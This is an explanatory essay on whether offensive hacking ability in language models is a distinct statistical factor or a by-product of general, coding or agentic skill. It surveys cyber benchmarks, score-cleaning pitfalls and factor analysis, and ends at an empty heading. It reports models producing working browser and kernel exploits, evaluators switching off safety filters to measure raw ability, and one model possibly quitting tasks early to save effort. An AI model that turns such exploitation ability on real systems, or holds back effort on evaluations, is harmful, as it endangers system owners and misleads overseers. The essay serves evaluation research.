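# Is offensive cyber ability a separate factor in language models, or does it follow general capability?

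## The question, and why it matters for filtering training data

The strongest large language models can write software, operate a computer and break into one. Offensive cyber capability is how well a model, given tools, finds and exploits weaknesses in software or networks, as measured by tests. Models that do well on coding and reasoning tests tend to do well on hacking tests too, but their hacking scores may still differ in ways the other scores don't predict. Comparing many models is one way to find out.

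The comparison starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way so that different systems' results are comparable. Many cyber benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the contestant has to solve a security problem, for instance by finding hidden information or getting past a defence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces these tasks to cybersecurity training. A cyber range is larger and simulates a network of several machines, where the model has to carry out many linked steps to reach its target.

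The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses both kinds. Its suite has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four difficulty levels, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and one of its ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete that range. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the networks in these ranges are small and have no defenders.

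Tests like these run the model as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the term has no widely accepted definition and lists five usual ingredients: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. In cyber testing, it means in practice that the model issues a command, reads the output, decides what to try next, and continues until it succeeds or its budget runs out. The tools, prompts and budgets around the model make up the harness, and they affect the score. AISI caps its smaller cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what recent models can do.

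In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, a model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs such as a program that passes its tests. Data filtering removes chosen material from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, because it weakened the unwanted skill just as much while doing less damage to harmless ones. For their largest models, filtering caused a 7000-fold slowdown on medical text, meaning that a developer would need thousands of times more computing power to get back to the same level.

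### What a factor is

Pupils who get high marks in one subject usually get high marks in others, for example in mathematics, physics, French and history. A factor is an unobserved quantity inferred from a pattern like this. Here the factor might be called "being good at school", and a single number for each pupil can reproduce much of a table of their marks, if some subjects are allowed to depend on it more than others. A subject's loading is how strongly it depends on the factor. A pupil's residual in physics is the difference between their actual mark and the mark the factor predicts.

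Charles Spearman made this observation about cognitive tests in 1904 and proposed a single underlying variable, general intelligence, to explain it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies his method to language models, using a table of models by benchmarks called the score matrix. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs correlated positively, at 0.82 on average. His sample is small, 39 models with more than half of the scores missing, and he calls the statistics provisional. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also supports a shared factor, with a larger sample of 156 models in which one factor explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks. This shared component is called general capability.

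A factor summarizes how scores move together, and it need not correspond to any single thing inside the person or the model. Krakauer separates this statistical regularity from the causal claim that one capacity produces it, which psychologists still dispute for human intelligence. He sees at least three possible sources for the pattern in language models. The models share an architecture and a training objective, and they learn from overlapping text. Later models are also better at everything than earlier ones, which would make any two benchmarks correlate even if they had nothing else in common.

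Factors also describe only differences between the test-takers in the table. If every pupil had the same excellent physics teacher, the teaching would raise all the physics marks but produce no physics factor.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose the school now sets two physics papers, and pupils who do well overall do well on both. General ability may explain everything the two papers have in common. They may have something further in common, but only because both need a lot of mathematics. Or some pupils may have a knack for physics that neither their general marks nor their mathematics marks would reveal. The three hypotheses about language models are the same, with hacking in place of physics and coding in place of mathematics.

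The general-only hypothesis is that cyber scores depend on general capability and on no other factor that benchmarks share. A model's standardised score on benchmark *j* is then λ*j* × *g* + *e*, where *g* is the model's general capability, λ*j* is the benchmark's loading, and *e* is a leftover peculiar to that model on that benchmark. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this single-factor model with the opposite extreme, where every benchmark measures its own ability and no two benchmarks correlate. The general-only hypothesis predicts that the correlation between any two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Among models with the same *g*, scores on two hacking tests should correlate no more with each other than with scores on a history quiz.

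The coding-or-agentic hypothesis adds to general capability a narrower ability that isn't specific to security. This might be skill at reading and writing code, or at staying on track through a long task. Krakauer's data give some reason to take the coding version seriously. He found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge, although some of his correlations may rest on as few as five models. If this hypothesis is right, a model that is better at hacking than its general capability predicts should also be better than predicted at coding or at completing long tasks.

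The cyber-specific hypothesis holds that several hacking benchmarks share a component that general, coding and agentic ability together don't explain. If so, models that score higher than predicted on one hacking test would tend to do so on the others, even though their coding and agentic scores were as expected.

Some invented numbers show how the three come apart, and how easily one could confuse them. Let two cyber benchmarks, A and B, have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on general capability, and let a coding benchmark have a loading of 0.8. For the coding-or-agentic case, add a coding factor, independent of *g*, with loadings of 0.3 on A, 0.4 on B and 0.5 on the coding benchmark. For the cyber-specific case, add a cyber factor instead, with the same 0.3 and 0.4 on A and B and nothing on the coding benchmark. The expected correlations are then:

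| Pair | General-only | Coding-or-agentic | Cyber-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber A and cyber B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Cyber A and coding | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Cyber B and coding | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The two cyber benchmarks correlate at 0.84 whether the ability they share beyond general capability is coding or security. Their partial correlation, which holds general capability fixed, is about 0.46 in both cases. A correlation that remains after controlling for general capability is therefore not enough to establish a separate cyber factor. Only the coding benchmark distinguishes the two explanations, and with real data one would want several coding and agentic benchmarks.

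The extra factor also raises the correlation between the two cyber tests by only 0.12 here, even though it is the only thing they share besides general capability. With twenty models, a correlation of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.11, so it is easy to find weak evidence either for or against a cyber-specific factor.

### Who has claimed what

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has stated most plainly that hacking skill is a by-product of general improvements. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model with striking security skills. The same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have these skills. They described the skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and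 added that the same improvements made the model much better at patching vulnerabilities.

This is a first-hand account of how a developer trained its model, and outsiders can't easily check it. It also doesn't settle which hypothesis is right. Two of the three causes that Carlini and colleagues name, code and autonomy, are the narrower abilities in the coding-or-agentic hypothesis, so their sentence fits that hypothesis at least as well as the general-only one. A cyber-specific factor is also still possible, because a developer who never sets out to teach hacking may still train its model on more security write-ups or low-level systems code than a rival does, and the difference could show up across hacking tests.

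In the same post, Carlini and colleagues describe giving two models a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asking for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, produced two in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Such a large jump in a single generation could reflect a separate cyber ability, but it could also reflect general improvement. An exploit requires many steps to succeed in a row, so modest gains at each step can sharply raise the overall success rate. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time completes the chain in about 0.6% of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about 60%. One score isn't enough to distinguish general improvement from a separate ability, which is a reason to look at many benchmarks and many models.

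AISI has been more careful. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, and then stated the idea as a conditional. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* paraphrases the institute as saying that if offensive cyber capability is emerging as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder's report drops the "if" and presents the by-product explanation as AISI's view. GPT-5.5's results weaken the idea that Anthropic stumbled on a training method no other company had, but they don't show that general gains were the cause, since both companies could have put more security work into training.

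In May 2026 AISI described software engineering as "a skillset related to cyber, but broader" and compared the rates of progress in the two. In February it had estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the cyber trend. The similar doubling times are suggestive, but they are consistent with all three hypotheses, because any two skills that developers improve at a similar pace will produce parallel curves. It would help to know whether the models that stand out on one curve also stand out on the other.

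By contrast, Irregular, a security company that tests offensive cyber skills and helped AISI build its advanced tasks, treats those skills separately. It published a taxonomy, *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, in 2024 and revised it in April 2025. The taxonomy covers only abilities unique to cybersecurity: reconnaissance, building malware and other security tools, using such tools, staying hidden, and gaining access through vulnerabilities or by deceiving people. Irregular acknowledges the objection that coding and cyber skills correlate highly in AI systems, so coding tests go a long way towards measuring cyber skill, and calls this "probably true".

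Irregular gives three reasons for leaving coding out anyway. The first is that there is no clean boundary around the correlated skills, since the same logic would require testing English proficiency too. The second is that cyber tests already exercise those skills implicitly. For example, a capable model given a long network capture, traffic logs and configuration files will write a program to parse them. The third is that the industry already pays enough attention to coding. Irregular also leaves out planning and agentic reasoning because they aren't unique to security, though it notes that weakness in them commonly held AI systems back.

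These are sensible reasons for a company deciding what to test, but they don't bear on whether a cyber-specific factor exists. Two different skills can still rise and fall together across every model built so far, as French and history marks do in most schools. Irregular's second reason even makes a separate factor harder to establish. If cyber tests also exercise coding, cyber scores partly measure coding ability, and so will some of what remains after accounting for general capability. Malware development is the hardest case. Irregular concedes that it overlaps significantly with general coding, but keeps the category because in its experience the skill is "distinct enough to be worth evaluating separately". That is a tester's judgement, and it would be good to have data that test it.

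*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, makes a stronger argument for a separate factor. It says that security work is harder to teach than other agentic skills because it needs specialised tools that most existing agents have not learnt to use, and because unusual cases unlike anything in training come up all the time. If so, models trained for security work should outperform others on hacking tests in particular, as the cyber-specific hypothesis predicts. But two months after the paper's release in February 2026, Anthropic reported a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system without, by the company's account, any such training. The argument may still hold for some areas of security, even if exploiting memory errors in well-known software doesn't need special training.

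### Why a developer would care

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but if the model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public, anyone who downloads it can try to train the refusals away. Filtering the training data could be a more durable safeguard, because the model never learns the skill. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering held up through 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, although AISI, in an October 2026 study of open-weight protein models, found it effective and selective but not necessarily durable. To filter out hacking ability, a developer first has to know what to remove. If offensive cyber capability has a component of its own, it may come from identifiable material, such as exploit code and accounts of past attacks, which a developer might be able to remove while keeping the model good at programming. If it is a by-product of general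 skill, or of coding skill, the text that teaches it is largely the same text that makes the model useful, so a filter would either achieve little or make the model much less useful.

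## Choosing and cleaning the cyber scores

Whoever builds the score matrix has to decide which benchmarks count as cyber tests and what number to enter for each model. Either decision can create a false cyber factor or hide a real one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made many such decisions to build a single cyber index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists about fifteen cyber benchmarks and explains what Epoch AI did to each before combining them.

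### Kinds of test

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest tests to run. WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of a 2024 benchmark of hazardous knowledge, has nearly 2,000 four-option questions. The model answers without tools or access to a computer system, so the test mainly measures memory and careful reading. Random guessing scores 25%.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compares security knowledge tests with practical ones. Leading models scored about 70% on knowledge, where scores had levelled off, but only 20–40% in contests where an agent has to protect its own services while breaking into an opponent's, and 22% on robots. The paper concludes that knowing about security doesn't imply being able to attack or defend. That may well be right, but the gap alone doesn't establish it, because percentages on different tests aren't comparable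 and the same gap could appear if the models ranked in the same order on both. A factor analysis depends on whether that order differs. The levelling-off is a better reason to keep knowledge tests out of the main cyber set, because a test on which strong models all score near 70% no longer separates them.

Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. In each, the model works in an isolated environment running Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and finishes by submitting a hidden string of text, the flag. The tasks include web applications, cryptography, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). They also reward ordinary skill with the command line and short scripts, and the cryptography tasks need some mathematics. AISI's 95-task suite also uses the capture-the-flag format, and AISI notes that its highest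 level, expert, typically requires deep knowledge of cybersecurity.

A third kind of test starts from a flaw that someone has already found. *CyberGym* (2025) collects 1,507 such flaws from 188 software projects. The model reads a description of the flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if it doesn't also happen in the repaired version. Most of the work is navigating and debugging a large, unfamiliar codebase, which good software engineers do routinely.

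Two newer benchmarks test whether a model can go beyond crashing a program and take control of it. *ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and gives credit for 16 separate capabilities. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any command. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 usually got stuck trying to break out of V8's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a flaw in the engine from spreading, while Mythos Preview nearly always got past it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into unauthorised code execution. This takes exact reasoning about memory and a long series of steps. GPT-5.4 made 444 calls per task on average and used 103 minutes of its two-hour limit.

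Scores on cyber ranges depend most on planning and sustaining a long task. Besides "The Last Ones", AISI has a range that simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing budget, and that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench* along the same lines, reasoning that isolated tasks miss the uncertainty and the dependencies between steps that define real campaigns.

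These other skills are the rival explanations from the coding-or-agentic hypothesis. Whatever the models' security skill, a cyber set made up of tests like CyberGym will lean towards measuring coding, and one made up of ranges will lean towards measuring long-task ability. A mixture is safer, provided the matrix also contains coding and agentic tests for comparison. Some candidates on Epoch's list, such as NL2Bash and Microsoft's CTI-REALM, are reasonable for a broad cyber index but shouldn't be in a set meant to measure offensive ability. In NL2Bash, the model only has to translate plain instructions into shell commands, so it is mostly a scripting test. In CTI-REALM, the model writes rules for detecting attacks, so it tests defence.

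### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness and then exploit it. Most public tests cover only the second step, because the model receives the flaw or a description of it at the start. Epoch found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still distinguishes between the best models. A cyber factor estimated from public scores is therefore largely an exploitation factor and should be called that.

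A model's skill at finding software flaws may not match its skill at exploiting them. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation but possibly a modest one in discovery. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited open-source project, used the model, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This evidence is anecdotal, and AISLE has a commercial interest, but it suggests that combining the two skills in one score could hide a real difference between models.

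A few tests do include discovery. In SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped to develop, the model has to find the weakness in a smart contract, a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency, as well as steal the funds. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* goes furthest, using real, defended systems with no planted flaws and no hint about where to look. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models on 100 private web applications without giving them the source code, and its best model solves 22. These tests are useful but cover few models, because each depends on one organisation's private tasks.

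### Maximum scores below 100%

Some benchmark tasks are impossible. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every flaw in ExploitGym, and they say some may not be exploitable. They told Epoch AI privately that they estimate 60–70% of the flaws in the benchmark allow code execution, so Epoch treats 65% as the maximum score.

A model that succeeds on 40% of the tasks has exploited 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%, of the exploitable flaws. Analysts usually convert such rates to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, because moving from 90% to 95% is harder than moving from 50% to 55%. The log-odds are ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41 for the raw score and ln(0.615 / 0.385) = 0.47 for the corrected score.

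If the model's general capability predicts exactly 0.47, the corrected score leaves a residual of zero and the raw score leaves a residual of −0.88. Although only the scoring differs, an analyst who used the raw score would report a model that is much worse at hacking than its general ability suggests.

One might hope that the statistics would take care of this, since any sensible method estimates each benchmark's difficulty, and a benchmark with impossible tasks will simply look harder. That works only if the error is the same for every model, and it isn't:

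| Raw score | Share of exploitable flaws | Log-odds, raw | Log-odds, corrected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | −2.94 | −2.48 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 30.8% | −1.39 | −0.81 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 61.5% | −0.41 | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 92.3% | 0.41 | 2.48 | 2.1 |

The difficulty estimate can absorb the roughly half a point that all models share. The rest lowers the strongest models' scores, so offensive ability would seem to lag behind general capability in the models that matter most to this question.

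The correction hardly matters for the results that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. The best model, Mythos Preview, exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17%. At that score, the error is only about 0.1 larger than for the weakest model. Epoch similarly found that its results don't change much for any assumed maximum of 50% or more. An analyst who extends the same data to stronger models can't assume the correction will remain this small.

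Epoch also lowers CyberGym's maximum, to 95%, because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It suspects that the true maximum is lower still and that the benchmark is essentially saturated. The long tasks in AISI's suite are essentially saturated too. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. ExploitBench may also have become saturated within months. The best average in May was 9.9 out of 16, but Penligent's *GPT-6 Astra Zero-Day*, a security vendor's blog post, cites a reported 100% for OpenAI's latest model. Saturation tends to hide a cyber factor, because two models at the maximum look equally able even if one is better. Leaving a benchmark's maximum uncorrected tends to make models look weaker at cyber tasks than they are.

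### How many attempts, and what counts as success

Many cyber scores are pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If attempts are independent and the model has probability *p* of solving a task, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This measure favours models whose results vary between attempts, and it also pushes scores towards the maximum faster. For example, if model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance on every task, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At pass@8, model A still has 50% and model B has 99.6%.

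Epoch's list mixes these rules. AISI's scores are pass@1, SCONE-bench is pass@8 and OpenAI's internal ranges are pass@16. For its capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI runs each task 16 times and reports pass@12. Different columns can use different rules, because each column's own difficulty and slope can adjust for its rule. Mixing rules within a column is harmful, and it is easy to do by accident because scores produced under different rules can share a benchmark name. For example, *CT0* (2026) reports two results that could both be called Cybench scores. The strongest models solve more than 80% of 33 tasks when they have three attempts, so the paper switches to 171 smaller subtasks with one attempt each, where the best model reaches 56.1%.

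The number of tasks also varies between studies. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran 39 Cybench tasks, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues used 38, and *Every Model Cheats* (2026) used only the 23 of medium difficulty. *CyberEvolver* (2026) left out eight of the 200 tasks in another set, NYU CTF Bench, because they wouldn't start reliably. A model tested only on the medium tasks will seem better or worse than models tested on other sets partly because the tasks differ.

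Budgets affect scores, just as the number of attempts does. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) counts an attempt as a failure once it has cost three dollars in model fees, so a price cut could raise a model's score. ExploitGym's limit is two hours, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of its tasks. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours for two models, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first half-hour, but Mythos Preview kept solving tasks. Tight budgets therefore shrink the gap between strong and weak models, especially on tests that need long effort. If the coding tests in a matrix have generous budgets and the cyber tests have tight ones, the best models will show a cyber shortfall that a larger budget would remove.

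The definition of success can matter as much. In ExploitGym, a model sometimes captures the flag through a different flaw from the one it was supposed to exploit. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 226 to 210 if every captured flag counts, and by 157 to 120 under the official rule, which counts only flags captured through the intended flaw. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on, 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits still worked, against 21 of GPT-5.5's. All three counts are defensible, but Mythos Preview's lead is 8% on the first, 31% on the second and more than 100% on the third. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 leads by 22 to 12. A residual built on one of these counts needs checking against the others.

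### The harness

In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests of how a model's environment and prompts affect its score. They tested ten frontier models from seven providers on all 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench, which come from a university's annual hacking contest. Replacing Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, with a Kali Linux environment containing more than 100 security tools raised the share of tasks solved by 9.5 percentage points. Once models had good tools, automatically written prompts and tips for each category of task often lowered scores. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks (59%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (52%).

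The choice of operating system changed scores by more than the gap between the two best models. Near the middle of the scale, 9.5 points is about 0.4 in log-odds, which could easily look like a cyber-specific surplus. Merves and colleagues caution that their scores reflect compatibility with the tools as well as reasoning ability.

Subtracting a fixed amount from a score can't correct for a better harness, because the benefit depends on the model. In *Cyber Model Arena*, which reports the security company Wiz's own measurements, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% in one harness and 59.3% in another, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.2% and 77% in the two harnesses it ran in. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that matching the model to the right framework could improve results in attack-and-defence contests by up to 2.6 times. When a developer tests its own model in its own harness, the score partly reflects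 how well the two match.

Using a single harness for every test also has a drawback. Epoch enters the four difficulty levels of AISI's suite as four benchmarks, and AISI runs all of them with the same simple agent scaffold. If that scaffold happens to suit one family of models, those models will do better than predicted on all four, and the effect of the shared scaffold would look like a cyber-specific factor. Shared tasks have the same effect. OpenAI's capture-the-flag set is a filtered part of NYU CTF Bench, so a matrix with both would count some tasks twice. An analyst can guard against this by averaging the columns that come from one organisation, or by checking that the factor still appears when its indicators come from different organisations.

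OpenAI rebuilt its capture-the-flag set-up between its o3 and GPT-5 models, so Epoch treats the old and new results as two separate benchmarks. This means fewer models have scores on the same benchmark, but combining the results would have made the effect of the new set-up look like progress.

### Refusals and safeguards

Refusals are the error most easily mistaken for a separate cyber factor. A model that refuses to attack things will score low on every cyber test and usually on no others, which is the pattern a separate factor would predict. Ceilings and budgets usually distort only one benchmark at a time.

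With OpenAI's default safety filters on, GPT-5.5 had no successes on ExploitGym under the default prompt, and in 88.2% of cases the filter stopped it before its first action. With the filters off, it exploited 120 flaws. Because filters can hide a model's ability in this way, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, switches off the safeguards of US closed models when it measures them. This makes the comparison a fairer measure of ability, though it doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do.

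Even with the filters off, a model keeps any reluctance it learned in training. Wang and colleagues recorded 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1 under research programmes that removed the filters. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws and spent an average of 14 minutes per task, while its predecessor exploited 15 and spent 67 minutes. Its run records show that it often decided early on that a flaw wasn't exploitable and stopped. It is hard to tell from the score whether this reflects poor judgement, and so a lack of ability, or a disposition to save effort.

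*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of ExploitBench in which the harness encourages a model that stops too early to use its remaining turns. Encouragement raised the average score out of 16 from 9.55 to 9.90 for Mythos Preview and from 4.30 to 5.51 for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Giving up early therefore explains part of GPT-5.5's deficit, but not much of it. Epoch uses the better of the two results for each model and flaw, which is sensible when the aim is to measure what a model can do.

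### Empty cells

Most models have no score on most of these benchmarks, and the gaps aren't random. Companies test their own models on private benchmarks, so OpenAI's cyber ranges have scores only for OpenAI models. We can't directly measure the correlation between two benchmarks with no models in common. The models with the most scores are also the strongest and most recent, which narrows the range of ability and makes correlations less stable.

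It is usually better to leave a missing score empty and use a method that can handle gaps than to fill it with a zero or an average. In *Every Model Cheats*, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages, and in 13 of them it used no tools. The paper excluded the run because it contained no valid attempts. A zero would have ranked Grok 4.20 last in the table for cyber ability. Filling a gap with the column's average pulls an outstanding model towards the middle. Epoch left a gap for one of AISI's ranges because AISI had reported that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but not the average number of steps that Epoch uses for other models. This omitted an important result, since no other model had completed that range.

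Different versions of a model also need separate rows. Mythos Preview has an early version and a stronger one from April 2026, and different organisations tested different versions. AISI found that only the newer version could complete both ranges. Epoch gives each version its own row. If they shared one, the model would look uneven across cyber tests, and some of that unevenness would end up in its residuals.

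### Checks for a usable set

Before estimating any factor, an analyst can go through the scores as follows:

- Include at least three exploitation benchmarks from different organisations, and keep knowledge, defence and discovery tests in separate groups.
- For every score, write down the model version, task list, number of attempts, budget, harness, and whether safeguards were on. Split a column where these differ.
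- Estimate each benchmark's real maximum, rescale, and repeat the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible values.
- Set aside benchmarks on which the models of interest are already near the maximum.
- Read a sample of failed runs. Mark refusals and runs without a real attempt as missing.
- Count how many models each pair of benchmarks has in common, and don't interpret a correlation that rests on a handful.

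## Reducing general ability to one or a few numbers

Judging whether a model is unexpectedly good at hacking requires a measure of general capability to set the expectation. Analysts derive that measure from the other columns of the score matrix, such as mathematics, science questions, programming and office work. They usually condense these columns in one of two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces them with a few weighted sums and shows how much of the variation in the scores each sum accounts for. An item response model assumes that one number can summarize each model's ability, and estimates that number along with the difficulty of every benchmark.

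### Principal component analysis, step by step

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a PCA of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the organisation's single scale of general capability. This PCA is a good running example because a note at the end of the article lists the choices made in the analysis.

The first choice is which models (rows) and benchmarks (columns) to keep. Epoch kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Some models can run at several reasoning settings, which control how much they work through a problem before answering. Epoch gave each of these models a single row with its best scores.

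Analysts then convert the scores to log-odds, as with the exploit success rates. They often also standardise each column, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the result.

Ordinary PCA needs a complete table, so Epoch filled in each missing score using the scores of the five most similar models, giving the closest more weight. If a model has no score on a mathematics test, and the five models most like it on other tests scored around 40%, it gets roughly 40%. This is sensible, but the models most similar to a Claude model will often be other Claude models, so the filled-in scores can make models in the same family look more alike than they are.

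Then the analyst extracts the components. Suppose there are *p* benchmarks, each standardised to have a variance of 1. The first principal component is the sum

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₚ*x*ₚ

where *x*₁ is a model's score on the first benchmark, *x*₂ its score on the second, and so on. The weights *w* are the ones that make *z* vary as much as possible from model to model, under the condition that their squares add up to 1. The second component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those that don't correlate with the first, and the process continues until there are as many components as benchmarks. The variances of all the components add up to *p*, so a component's share of the variance is its own variance divided by *p*.

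If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, their first principal component weights them equally and captures (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of the variance. If they don't correlate, each component captures 50%. For *p* benchmarks that all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component captures (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p* of the variance.

The last decision is how many components to keep. Random numbers have principal components too, and some are larger than others by chance. In a table of pure noise with 100 models and 40 benchmarks, the largest component has a variance of about 2.5, although the average is 1. Parallel analysis therefore generates random tables of the same shape as the real one and keeps only the components that are larger than their random counterparts.

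Parallel analysis is a strict test for every component after the first, because the variances have a fixed total. If the first of 40 components takes half of the variance, the other 39 have 20 units between them, or about 0.5 each. To pass, the second must still have more variance than the second component of random data, which is about 2.3 for a table of that size, so a real but modest second ability can easily fail.

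### Half the variance in one study, 97% in another

The first component captures about half of the variance in Epoch AI's data. The weights Epoch AI lists for it are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. A model scores high on this component by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks, so it is reasonable to call the component general capability.

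The second component is borderline in the parallel analysis, and the rest look like noise. The second component's largest positive weights are on agentic tests, such as OSWorld, where the model operates a desktop computer, and it has negative weights on two visual tests and the hardest FrontierMath tier. The post's first interpretation was "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague then pointed out that the component distinguished Claude models from others. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

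This component is weak evidence by itself, and the way Epoch filled the gaps may have made the component stronger. But it matters for cyber scores because hacking tests are mostly agentic. If an analyst controls only for the first component, a Claude model that is better at agentic work than its general capability predicts will probably also score higher than predicted on hacking tests. That would look like extra cyber ability, but it would support the coding-or-agentic hypothesis.

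The earlier *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found a much simpler pattern in the scores of 77 base models (pretrained but not post-trained) on eight benchmarks. The top three components explain about 97% of the variance, and the first alone explains nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues describe the first as general capability, the second as reasoning, with an emphasis on mathematics and coding, and the third as mainly programming.

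These figures don't show that models had one or three abilities in 2024 and have since become more complicated. The 97% is the total for three components, so Epoch's half should be compared with the "nearly 80%". Three components of an eight-column table would also capture at least 37.5% of the variance even if the columns were unrelated. The remaining gap has several likely causes.

The range of models is probably the most important reason the two studies differ. Ruan and colleagues included 21 families, from models with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one with 180 billion. A model needs at least eight scores on recent benchmarks to enter Epoch's table, which favours well-known, capable models. Suppose a typical benchmark has 4 units of variance from general capability and 1 unit of its own, so general capability explains 80% of the variance. If the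 analyst keeps only models whose general capability is spread half as widely, the shared variance falls from 4 units to 1 and general capability explains only 50%, though neither the models nor the benchmark has changed. Range alone could in principle produce the whole difference.

The benchmarks also differ. Most of the eight that Ruan and colleagues used are short text questions testing knowledge, common sense or school mathematics, whereas Epoch's pool includes video, computer-aided design, games and office work. Less similar tests share less variance. Ruan and colleagues also had to fill in less than 1% of their table, which can hardly have affected their result. Epoch's table has far more gaps, and filling them could lower the shared variance by adding noise or raise it by copying scores from similar models.

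The programming component is relevant because a cyber component would have to appear in the same way. Ruan and colleagues had only one programming test, HumanEval. A component can rest on a single benchmark, so PCA can't distinguish a general ability to program from whatever is peculiar to HumanEval. But their sample includes families trained specifically on code, such as StarCoder and CodeLlama, which could make programming ability vary separately from everything else. A cyber component would probably also need some developers to put more effort into security than others.

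### Using the components to predict other scores

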